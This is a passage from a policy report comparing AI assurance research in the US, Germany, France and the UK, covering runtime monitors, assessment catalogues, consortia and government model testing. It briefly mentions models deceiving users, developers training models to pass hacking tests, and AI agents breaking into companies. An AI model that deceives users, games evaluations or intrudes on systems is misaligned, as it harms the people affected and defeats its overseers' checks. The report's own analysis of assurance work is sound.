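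The undersea vehicle had to inspect equipment on the seabed without a map of the area. According to DARPA, it used much less time and energy and did in one mission what would normally take several. These are benefits of autonomy rather than evidence of safety, though a sponsor that wants both can easily confuse them. Neema acknowledged that the methods needed to handle larger systems, more hazards and changing environments before anyone could use them in real deployments.

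### What happened to the tools?

DARPA had promised public tools that companies could add to their own design software. The programme's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that DARPA released them through an online platform for researchers and planned to release them through the Pentagon's AI centre. The charts also list workshops and a competition for neural network verification tools among the programme's outputs.

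In June 2026, much of the text on the public Assured Autonomy Tools Portal was still Latin placeholder text, and the latest announcement was for a 2024 conference. The portal listed Vanderbilt's design studio, which lets engineers collect data, train a network, test it and build an assurance case in one place, but it didn't show which tools were still maintained. Teams may maintain their software elsewhere, and a research team has good reason to maintain a tool it still uses. But a manufacturer needs the tool to be maintained even after the research team stops using it, because the manufacturer may have to defend the tool's results to a regulator ten years later.

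The taxiing problem has lasted better than the portal. A Canadian team used a small version of the network in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), with money from Canadian public bodies and a company, Auxon. The researchers thanked a colleague, Corina Păsăreanu, for pointing them to the model. This is a clear spillover, since a foreign team and its corporate sponsor benefited from American research they hadn't paid for. Researchers can also compare new methods on the same aircraft, although a method that does well on one small, familiar network may do much worse on a real product.

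Companies learned from the programme mainly by taking part. Collins and Boeing worked on the taxiing monitor, and Darren Cofer of Collins and his colleagues flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with a runtime monitor. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this flight test. None of this shows that either company has used the methods in a product it sells.

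The Pentagon's operational test office listed DARPA's programme on its website in May 2022. The entry describes the programme's aims and names a project lead, but it doesn't mention any weapon or vehicle that the office had tested with the programme's tools.

The programme also drew on an existing standard. Collins based its monitor's design on ASTM F3269, a standard for keeping uncrewed aircraft within safe limits when their software is too complex to verify fully. ASTM, an American standards body, published it in 2017, before the programme's research began, and Collins traced the idea to a 2013 Air Force report. Runtime assurance has since been used for much more than taxiing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety filter on an F-16 test jet and cites work on the ASTM standard, but this line of research began before the programme and can't be credited to it.

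The programme may have had more influence through the people who worked on it. Cofer had served on a certification committee at RTCA, a body that writes aviation standards, according to the biographical note to Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Someone with that experience can bring a programme's lessons to later committees, including those now working on aviation standards for machine learning. Such influence is hard to trace, and it depends on an employer willing to pay for the committee work after DARPA's money runs out.

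### The next DARPA programme

DARPA assessed Assured Autonomy in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), which invited proposals for a successor programme. It credited Assured Autonomy with tools that explore a vehicle's behaviour thoroughly, monitors that detect departures from expected behaviour, and a framework for assurance cases. But the tools found faults faster than engineers could fix them. Engineers could only retrain the network, which might not remove the fault or help in new situations. Monitors kept the vehicle safe, but they took over so often that it could fail to complete its mission.

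ANSR therefore tries to build networks that need outside correction less often. It combines learning from data with explicit rules and logic, an approach that Galois' *Assured Learning* had already explored within Assured Autonomy. DARPA gave the example of a controller that learns from data but becomes a short program that engineers can read and verify. Other ANSR teams develop assurance methods for these hybrid systems, and the programme plans to demonstrate an autonomous craft surveying a busy city.

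This makes sense for a military drone with limited computing power. DARPA also argued that the trend towards models with hundreds of billions of parameters was unsustainable because they need so much computing power and data. Companies have kept building very large models, which are now far more capable than those of 2022, so DARPA's main successor programme directed research away from the systems that now raise some of the hardest assurance questions.

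### Do the methods work for large general-purpose models?

Boeing could sum up its requirement for TaxiNet as staying within 1.5 metres of a line. Nobody can sum up all the duties of a large general-purpose model so briefly, because the same model may write software and answer medical questions.

Runtime monitors are the easiest of the programme's methods to transfer, because they don't require anyone to understand the inside of the model. AI companies already screen requests and answers with software, though this is a looser kind of monitor than the one on Boeing's aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for physical machines. It sets out a research agenda for using foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, in testing, verification and runtime assurance. Monitors and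 safety constraints would determine whether a learning-enabled controller may stay in charge, and only actions that pass these checks would reach the machine. The aim is to stop relying on a component once the evidence of its competence is no longer good enough. DARPA described a very similar aim in 2017, but the paper offers a research plan rather than test results.

Assurance cases also transfer fairly well, since they can use any type of evidence, and AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about their largest models. Updating such a case automatically is harder because each claim needs a measurable condition, and a model's willingness to deceive its user is harder to measure than a condition like rain.

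Component contracts can help if engineers write the guarantee for the software around the model. For example, a bank could let a model draft payments and use an ordinary program to refuse any payment above a fixed limit. Engineers could verify that program completely. This would protect the bank from payments above the limit, but not from bad advice.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more doubtful. Large models learn from such a wide range of text that it's hard to say what would count as unfamiliar. A dangerous request can also consist of ordinary words, so the Vanderbilt method could give it a reassuringly low score.

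Formal verification has the furthest to go. Researchers had to shrink a network with two million parameters before they could prove anything about its steering, and the models DARPA referred to in 2022 were about 100,000 times larger than the original network. Nobody is known to have proved a comparable safety property for a complete model of that size. Faster verification tools would not be enough, because somebody would first have to write down the property to be proved.

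## How have Germany and France used applied-research institutes for AI assurance?

It was unclear who would maintain DARPA's tools after the programme's funding ended. A permanent institute is better placed to maintain a method. In Germany, a Fraunhofer institute wrote a free catalogue for assessing AI systems, which it still offers alongside paid assessments. In France, a research institute led large industrial companies in a four-year programme that produced an engineering method and a collection of more than 60 software components. Outside researchers have tested the German catalogue and published the problems they found, but the French programme has tried its methods on more real industrial problems.

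### How Fraunhofer earns its money

Fraunhofer spent €3.6 billion in 2025, of which €3.2 billion went on contract research, its core activity. Fraunhofer's *Finances* divides the income for this research into three parts:

| Source of income | Amount in 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Base funding from federal and state governments | About €1 billion | 29% |
| Publicly funded projects | €1,254 million | 40% |
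| Companies | €966 million | 31% |

Base funding is what remains after subtracting the other two amounts. The federal research ministry pays 90% of it and the states pay the rest. German governments also supplied €941 million of the project money, and the remainder came from the EU, foundations, universities and others. Companies paid €768 million for contracts and €198 million in licence fees. Public bodies therefore covered nearly two-thirds of the cost of contract research.

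Fraunhofer keeps base funding to no more than a third of its budget so that its institutes have to find clients. It also judges each institute partly by the share of its money that comes from outside. An institute earns a fee for testing one company's camera but earns nothing directly for publishing a general way to test cameras, although the publication may attract clients. This arrangement favours practical methods that lead to paid work. Base funding is meant to support basic research that no single client would pay for, but institutes have less reason to spend years on it.

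But public project money also counts as outside income, so a government can make a general assurance method worth an institute's time by funding it as a project.

### The Certified AI project

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has used an applied-research institute for AI assurance since March 2021, through a project called Certified AI. Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for data analysis and AI near Bonn, leads the project. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the project aims to develop and standardise test criteria, methods and tools so that people can compare assessments of different AI systems. It was due to end in February 2026, but the partners extended it to December 2026.

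The other partners are legal scholars at the University of Cologne, computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Bonn, innovation researchers at RWTH Aachen University, and DIN, Germany's national standards body. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is an associated partner, as are about 25 other organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

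DIN runs "user circles", in which a wider group discusses the project's results and checks them against real uses. DIN was therefore involved while the researchers were still developing their methods, whereas SEMI took over SEMATECH's cost model only after several years of work.

### The assessment catalogue, step by step

The institute's best-known product is its AI assessment catalogue, which Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) published in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The German original appeared in July 2021, only four months after Certified AI began, so a lot of the work must have been done earlier. The catalogue's six "dimensions" of trustworthiness, for instance, come from a 2019 white paper by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The state's economics ministry supported its development, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment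 Catalog*, and the catalogue is free.

Developers can use the catalogue to prepare their documentation, and assessors can use it to examine a finished system. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **System profile.** The developer describes what the system does, its inputs and outputs, where people will use it and how its parts fit together.
2. **Protection needs.** For each dimension, the developer or assessor rates the damage that a failure could cause as low, medium or high. The dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. A dimension with a low rating needs no further work.
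3. **Risk analysis.** Each remaining dimension has several risk areas. For each one, the developer works out what could go wrong and how much risk would be acceptable.
4. **Criteria.** The developer turns these objectives into measurements with target values, or into written requirements where measurement is impossible.
5. **Measures.** The developer documents what it has done about the data, the AI component, the software around that component, and the system's operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence may be a written explanation, a test report or a description of a process.
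6. **Overall assessment.** For each risk area, the developer or assessor compares the evidence with the criteria and records any gaps. A gap does not automatically mean that the system fails.
7. **Final judgement.** The assessor rates the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The assessor then considers conflicts between dimensions, for example where greater transparency would help attackers, and reaches a verdict on the whole system.

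The result is much like an assurance case. An assessor can rely on the developer's test results or run new tests, and Poretschkin and colleagues note that independent tests give more assurance.

Reliability is the only dimension that cannot have a low rating. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if wrong answers did no harm, the owner could replace the system with one that gives random answers, and there would be little point in assessing it.

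The catalogue covers systems with a single AI component and does not address how several components interact. It also leaves out ordinary code quality and hardware security, for which other procedures exist. More importantly, it sets no minimum scores. Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to work for every kind of AI application, and a threshold that suits one would be too lax or too strict for another. Developers must therefore choose and justify their own targets.

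### A camera that inspects welds

Suppose a carmaker wants to use a camera and a neural network to find bad welds on car frames. The system photographs each weld and marks it "pass" or "check", and an inspector looks at those marked "check". The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the catalogue.

Fairness gets a low rating because the camera photographs metal and makes no decisions about people, while reliability gets a high one because a weak frame could injure someone. The developer then describes the ordinary conditions in which the network has to work. For example, three types of weld, four thicknesses of steel and five levels of lighting would give 60 combinations.

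The developer should also measure the share of bad welds that the system finds, because accuracy is a poor measure of success here. In a trial of 10,000 welds, 100 are bad. The system marks 97 of these for checking, along with 198 of the 9,900 good welds. It is right about 97 + 9,702 = 9,799 welds, an accuracy of 98%. A system that passed every weld would find none of the bad ones, yet it would be right about 9,900 welds, an accuracy of 99%.

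| Criterion | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad welds found | At least 99% | 97% | No |
| Good welds wrongly marked | At most 3% | 2% | Yes |
| Combinations with test images | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 | No |
| Labels checked by two inspectors | All | All | Yes |
| Bad welds found with a dirty lens | At least 95% | 96% | Yes |

The coverage test follows the simplest method in the catalogue, which divides the possible inputs into a grid and checks whether every cell contains data. One photograph is enough to fill a cell, so an assessor should also count the photographs in each cell.

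The dirty lens belongs to the risk area called robustness, which covers disturbances that the network should be able to handle. A glove over the lens belongs to a separate risk area, because nobody can expect a correct answer. For such images, the developer must show that the system detects them, and it might then send them to an inspector. The other reliability areas cover whether the network estimates its own uncertainty realistically and whether it keeps working when conditions change, such as when the factory buys steel from a new supplier.

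The developer must, among other things, show that no image appears in both the training data and the test data, and search systematically for weaknesses. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a network that was meant to recognise ships but relied mainly on the pattern of waves on the water. The weld network could make a similar mistake if inspectors had put a chalk mark next to every bad weld before photographing it. It would then do very well on the test images but fail on unmarked welds in the factory.

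At the overall assessment, two criteria remain unmet. The developer could deal with the six missing combinations by collecting more images or by leaving those welds to human inspectors. The three missed welds are harder to address. The developer might argue that a later strength test would catch them, and an assessor might accept that argument for a bracket but not for a joint that protects passengers in a crash.

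The same system would have met the target if the developer had set it at 95% instead of 99%, so the justification for the target is probably the most important part of the file. The catalogue makes the developer's choice visible but doesn't determine what the target should be.

Checking that a system meets a strict target also takes many bad welds. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of them, the developer would have to test about 300 without a single miss. If one weld in a hundred is bad, collecting that many would mean photographing about 30,000 welds from normal production. Making bad welds on purpose would be quicker, but the developer would then have to show that they look like accidental ones.

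The institute has also built software to find weak spots in AI systems. Poretschkin, who leads its assurance work, explained the approach in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an announcement for an industrial trade fair. Engineers first describe the possible inputs by meaningful properties, and the tools then look for errors. Some of the tools came out of Certified AI. In the weld example, the properties might be steel thickness and lighting. The engineers might discover that the system found all 90 bad welds in ordinary conditions but only seven of the ten on thin steel in dim light, a difference that the overall figure of 97% would have hidden. *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, by Headecke, Mock and colleagues, describes a platform for running such tools.

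### Trials of the catalogue

The most detailed published trials come from Austria. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used the catalogue to assess software that recognises emotions in faces, part of an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They rated four dimensions as medium and examined two of them, reliability and fairness.

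The system did not pass. Its reliability might have been good enough with more testing and better documentation, but its developers had never defined which groups it should treat equally or how to measure equal treatment. The development team had moved on years earlier, so nobody could fix the problems or fill all the gaps in the documentation.

Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough and well organised, particularly in separating the AI model from the system around it. But it took a long time to complete, some questions were nearly identical, and there was little guidance on how to answer them. It also covers documents, not the code itself. That could suit a company that wants to keep its code secret, but an assessor who reads only documents may miss faults that the developer hasn't noticed.

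The three researchers showed this a year later in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). They rebuilt the emotion software to test and improve it. The old system's documents had reported its accuracy, which was about 54% in the rebuilt version. Tests showed that the network's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% that would mean complete uncertainty among four emotions.

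They then used a larger network and more training images, and labelled the images by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. They judged that the new system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, and concluded that the catalogue was most useful as a guide during development.

The improvement is real, but the pass is less convincing because the catalogue prescribes no minimum accuracy and the people who built the system also assessed it. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images for this group and accepted the result because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. If 79% is the new network's average confidence for all images, the network is also overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. An outside assessor might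 have treated that as a fault under the catalogue's heading of uncertainty estimation.

Other researchers have similarly complained about the amount of work. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI, but also cumbersome. Because the catalogue sorts measures by type of risk, an engineer looking for all its data requirements has to consult all six dimensions. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) applies the catalogue to a job-matching system and describes the process as effective but heavy on documentation.

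None of these trials involved a product on sale. Autischer and colleagues recommend a trial with such a product as the next step. It would show whether a company with deadlines is willing to complete the whole catalogue, and whether an assessor without a stake in the product would accept the company's targets.

### From the catalogue to German standards work

Work on DIN SPEC 92006, a specification for AI testing tools, began in April 2024, and DIN published it in February 2026. The publication record for Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues' *DIN SPEC 92006:2026-02 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also lists Poretschkin and Daniel Becker, who both worked on the catalogue. The specification covers tools that test properties such as robustness, reliability and discrimination, but not tools that check documentation, so it is closer to the institute's testing software than to the catalogue's questionnaire.

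DIN (2026) lists the document as a publicly available specification, not a full standard. Its subject and authors suggest that it is probably linked to Certified AI, but the work may not have originated with that project. A 2022 national standardisation roadmap had also recommended new standards for AI. A different institute was involved in another specification, on measuring uncertainty in machine learning (Fraunhofer IESE, *DIN SPEC 92005*).

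*Verifiable AI quality* (VDE, 2025) announced a quality standard for low-risk AI that reflects the catalogue's structure more clearly. VDE, a German technology association that also tests and certifies products, developed the standard with Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC and two specialist testing organisations in a national project called MISSION KI. It has six quality dimensions and begins with an analysis of protection needs, as the catalogue does. Companies can carry out the assessment themselves through an online portal and receive a report to show customers. The partners call the document a standard, but they wrote it as a project team, not through a standards body's formal procedure.

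Standards could also be published in machine-readable form, so that software can test AI models against them automatically. *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), from DKE, Germany's standards organisation for electrical engineering, records a workshop on this subject where Fraunhofer IAIS presented its work on test platforms. According to DKE's slides, automatic testing needs unambiguous, measurable requirements. The catalogue leaves most targets to the developer, so the parties involved would first have to agree on targets for each kind of product.

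DIN says Certified AI's results are meant to feed into European and international standards, but it lists none that have come from them. The EU's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, relies on European standards that are still incomplete. The institute finished the catalogue before the Act was final, and working through it does not prove that a system complies with the Act.

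The institute also sells help with much of this work. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* include identifying the relevant standards, building safeguards into a client's system, developing test requirements, and testing the system and writing a report. The same page includes the free catalogue. This suits the Fraunhofer model, because a company that finds the catalogue too laborious might hire the institute. Working with clients should also help the institute improve its criteria, but it has a conflict of interest because it both writes the criteria and sells assessments against them.

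### France's programme with large companies

France began with the companies' own systems in the Confiance.ai programme, which ran from January 2021 to September 2024. IRT SystemX, a research institute for digital engineering near Paris, led the programme, and the government funded it through France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), a press release, gives a budget of €45 million over four years, or about €11 million a year.

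The core members were four research organisations and nine companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. Some of the companies compete or supply one another, but an industrial gas producer, a shipbuilder and a carmaker have little reason to hide a testing method from each other. This resembles the mix of members that Branstetter and Sakakibara's research on Japanese consortia would support.

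Eleven laboratories joined Confiance.ai in 2021 to work on scientific problems, mostly through doctoral theses. Start-ups joined later. By March 2024 it had 25 industrial and 17 academic partners, according to *Confiance.ai Day*, an announcement by CEA-List, one of the French research institutes involved.

The partners chose six practical problems at the start: understanding road scenes from a camera, inspecting welds, inspecting other products by camera, interpreting aerial photographs, predicting demand for liquid air, and preventing drones from colliding. They planned to have a first version of their tools, with more than 20 components, ready for use within the programme by the end of 2021. In March 2024 they made the method and the open-source components available to everyone.

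### What the French method contains

The partners call their method "end-to-end" because it covers a product's whole life, from design to operation. The term is unrelated to end-to-end driving systems. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists nine groups of components.

Six of the groups follow the engineering work. One covers the whole process, and the other five cover managing data, managing model versions, evaluating components, installing them, and supervising the system in operation. The remaining three groups provide tools for robustness, explainability and uncertainty, which engineers may need at several stages.

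For a weld camera, engineers might start by describing the welds and lighting the system must handle, then collect and check images for those conditions. They would then train the network, test it with blurred or dark images, and examine which parts of an image influenced its decision. After installation, a monitor would detect images unlike those in the training data. If the factory later changed its lighting, the engineers could return to the data stage and repeat only the affected tests.

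The French method and the German catalogue overlap, but the catalogue sets out for developers and assessors what evidence a trustworthy system needs, while the French components help engineers produce it. A company could use the French software to measure how well its weld-inspection network copes with blurred images, then record the result under "robustness" in the German catalogue.

By March 2024 the programme had published 120 documents and made more than 60 software components available. It had developed 30 of these components and evaluated the others, which helps companies choose between existing tools.

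### Did the companies use it?

Renault is the most informative case. It had already shown that an AI system could check welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where a human operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds. The partners used the programme's tools to evaluate the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring, which CEA-List describes as the first evaluation of the complete method. Like SEMATECH's members, the quality managers had good reason to want rigorous evidence. It is not clear from the announcement whether they were satisfied or whether the system went into use.

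Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles in its inventory, but rain, snow and darkness caused mistakes. With the programme's help, it added software that removes water droplets and snowflakes from the images and makes night scenes look like daytime. The original network could then process the images without retraining. Air Liquide reported fewer counting errors at night and precision above 98%.

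This is a practical improvement, but its size is hard to judge without the earlier figure. If precision has its usual technical meaning, it is the share of detected bottles that are really there, so it leaves out bottles the system missed. The new software also needs its own assurance, because a program that alters images could remove a bottle along with the snowflakes.

Thales applied the method to a system that finds objects in aerial photographs. It checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and measured and monitored performance. According to the announcement, these are necessary first steps towards using a learning component in a critical system, which suggests that Thales was not yet doing so.

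All three accounts come from the programme's partners. They are good evidence that large companies used the tools on real problems, but weaker evidence that the tools changed a safety decision. An independent trial like the Austrian one would help, particularly if it reported which components were hard to use and which faults they missed.

### The association and the CSIA project

The partners began planning for the end of the programme before its funding ran out, and in March 2024 they announced a foundation to maintain the method and spread its use. This led to the European Trustworthy AI Association, which IRT SystemX founded with large industrial companies. According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, the association is open to companies of any size, laboratories, regulators and certification organisations.

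The association now maintains the method and the software components. This arrangement is better than the one Trusted Autonomous Systems made for its maritime code, but riskier than SEMATECH's handover to SEMI. SEMI was already well established, while the French partners had to create a new organisation and will have to persuade members to keep supporting it.

New research resumed in June 2026, about 21 months after Confiance.ai ended. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced a four-year project called CSIA, whose French name means "trust in AI systems". The project covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or logical rules. The earlier programme had largely left both for later.

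The partners plan to test their work on about ten problems, including a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, a system that helps air traffic controllers decide the order of arrivals and departures, and one that suggests routes for ships. The same tools will have to support very different levels of proof, because a wrong answer from the chatbot is mostly a nuisance, while a wrong landing sequence could cause delays or worse. The partners also want to adapt the method to the AI Act and to emerging aviation standards.

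CSIA began with six companies, of which Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales had been founding members of Confiance.ai. Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Renault and Valeo were not among the six, so two of the three companies whose results the programme had advertised were absent when the next round of research began. The five companies may still support the association, and the project is open to new partners.

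### How the two countries compare

The public share of the cost is hard to compare. Fraunhofer publishes detailed accounts for the whole society, but they do not show how much any one institute spends on assurance. DIN names the state ministry as Certified AI's funder but does not give a budget or the value of the associated organisations' contributions. The French press release gives the total of €45 million but does not divide it between the government and the companies. The figures therefore do not show how much the nine large companies were willing to pay, which would have helped show how much they valued the research.

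Both countries have been fairly open with their methods. Anyone can read the German catalogue or download the French programme's open-source components. France has probably gone further, because a company can run software immediately but may need expert help to complete the German catalogue's long questionnaire. Neither project has been as open about failures. The most detailed public account of a system failing the German assessment concerns an art installation. The French announcements describe only successes, although a carmaker would learn more from the welds that Renault's system missed.

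Germany has a more secure way of maintaining a method than France. Fraunhofer IAIS has a department for AI assurance, whose staff can continue to use and revise the catalogue after Certified AI ends in December 2026. But they have to fit revisions around paid work, and the English edition is still a translation of a text from 2021. The institute has published separate guidance on foundation models, which have become far more important since then.

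The French association's main purpose is maintenance, but companies can use much of what it maintains without joining, so they have less reason to become members. CSIA partly solves this problem by working on its partners' own systems. Thales and Safran will get tools adapted to their products, while Renault and Airbus can wait for the general improvements and use them for free.

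## How do governments and frontier AI companies cooperate on assurance research now?

A government that wants better ways of testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, has to get much of what it needs from the few companies that own them. These companies also control much of the computing power behind the models and employ most of the people who know how they work. A good university laboratory could not build a frontier model. Renault and Thales brought their own systems to the French programme, but such a laboratory could have built something close to a weld-inspecting camera.

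Having so few companies also changes the economics of joint research. By Flamm and Wang's rule, a dollar of shared research must be worth more than 25 cents to each company in a group of four, compared with 10 cents in a group of ten. But a group of four is more likely to collapse if one company stays out.

Methods also become outdated quickly. A test of dangerous chemistry knowledge stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, and a test designed for a chatbot may miss what the same model can do as an agent, using other software on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, funds new research partly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

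Speed matters because new models can make a testing method obsolete before it has recovered its cost. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and saves each company that uses it $4 million a year. If it stays useful for six years, one company saves $24 million and could sensibly pay for it alone. If it becomes obsolete after nine months, one company saves only $3 million, but four companies together save $12 million, so a joint project is barely worthwhile. If the four spend six of those nine months negotiating, they save only $4 million in total and the project loses money.

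### The NIST consortium

The largest American effort to bring companies and government together on assurance research is a consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST (2023) called for members in November 2023, a day after the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would house the consortium. It described the consortium as a place for both discussion and shared research projects. Members would contribute expertise, models, data or products, and could provide infrastructure or host visiting researchers.

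The consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST (2024) lists Anthropic and Apple among them, as well as Bank of America, the model-testing organisation Apollo Research and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. By December the consortium had more than 290 members.

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint work with outside organisations but cannot pay them. Members also had to pay $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, which comes to $290,000 a year for 290 members. SEMATECH, by comparison, charged even its smallest members $1 million each. The low fee lets charities and universities join, but it pays for very little research. In-kind contributions could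 be worth far more, though they depend on what each member chooses to offer.

Government funding was also uncertain. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, told VentureBeat that the institute was an "unfunded mandate" because the president had created it by executive order and Congress had not provided a budget. A group of senators had asked for $10 million.

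In its first year the consortium worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content such as AI-made images, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and the safety and security of models. Members met in person for the first time in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented three pieces of work:

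- findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- lessons on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons
- an assessment of what makes it hard to prevent misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

This was reasonable progress for ten months of mostly unpaid work. The template came closest to something an organisation could use, while the other two mainly described problems and next steps.

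### What became of the consortium after 2025?

NIST expected to accept new applications to the consortium in 2025, but in June of that year Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the consortium's parent institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that the consortium had done little for some time.

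The new consortium still works on measurement, but it also has to promote innovation and the use of American AI. In October NIST's application page described its subject as the measurement of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Six task groups now divide the work:

| Task group | What it is supposed to produce |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | "Zero drafts", which are early drafts of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies |
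| Annotation for risks | A tool kit for an existing NIST programme that assesses the effects of AI |
| Evaluation methods | A list of the most important gaps and open questions |
| Limitations of generative AI | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, for use in intelligence analysis |
| Documentation | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
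| Chemical and biological security | Shared lessons on evaluation; NIST is restarting this group |

The group on generative AI's limitations looks most like a research project, because it works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Most of the others collect and organise what their members already know. The relaunch announcement describes their plans but mentions no finished document from the consortium's first two years.

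The consortium's paperwork is slow for a field where methods become outdated within months. Existing members have to sign an amended CRADA that names everyone who takes part, even informally. If a member later adds an engineer, that person cannot take part until NIST returns another signed amendment. NIST also decides who may join any separate groups on national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

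NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium. A company can therefore join without risk that the research will expose a fault in its model, which probably helped the consortium attract so many members. But somebody else then has to find out how well a method works on the models people use.

The amended agreement limits members' public comments about the consortium to one approved statement, and NIST asks to review opinion articles before publication. NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a sign that their products are safe, but the restriction also makes it hard for a member to complain publicly that a task group is achieving nothing.

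### Testing agreements with individual companies

The parent body changed its name again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The original institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISSI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also leads a taskforce on national security risks, which by May 2026 included experts from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

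Unlike the consortium, these agreements let government scientists try their methods on real frontier models. A company may also be more open with one government body than with a group of its competitors. But a method developed this way helps other researchers only if the centre publishes it.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Congress began asking why in August. The centre's website still showed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre could test GLM-5.2 without an agreement because anyone could download it, but it needs American companies' consent to test their unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit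 and fund outside evaluators.

The centre is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has been filling in.

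The White House has become more involved in testing AI models. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing whether models can hack into computer systems, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train models to pass it. But the White House could publish the general procedure without the test questions, so that outside researchers could look for weaknesses in the procedure.

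In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST is trying out a platform, AI Technology Evaluation, that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

### Britain's consortium and measurement centre

Britain divides the work among several bodies. The technology ministry's assurance roadmap of September 2025 promised a consortium to professionalise the assurance market, a skills framework, guidance on the information assessors need, and the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, the only one of the four that would pay for new methods.

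The ministry planned to take the fund's first applications in spring 2026, according to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*. techUK's *One year on* reports that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, now leads a Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. The government seems to have moved at least some of the work from a grant competition to a permanent laboratory. That should make it easier to maintain a method after a project ends, as Fraunhofer can in Germany, but it may give outside teams less chance to propose ideas NPL's scientists would not have considered.

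The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. The ministry convened it, and BCS, a professional body for computing, leads it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the other founding members include NPL, the national standards and accreditation bodies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. No AI developer is a founding member, but companies that build, buy or use AI can give their views through an advisory group led by techUK.

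The consortium has five areas of work, and each should produce something in the first year:

1. A framework of the skills that an AI assessor needs.
2. A voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering assessors.
3. Requirements for the information that different kinds of assessment need.
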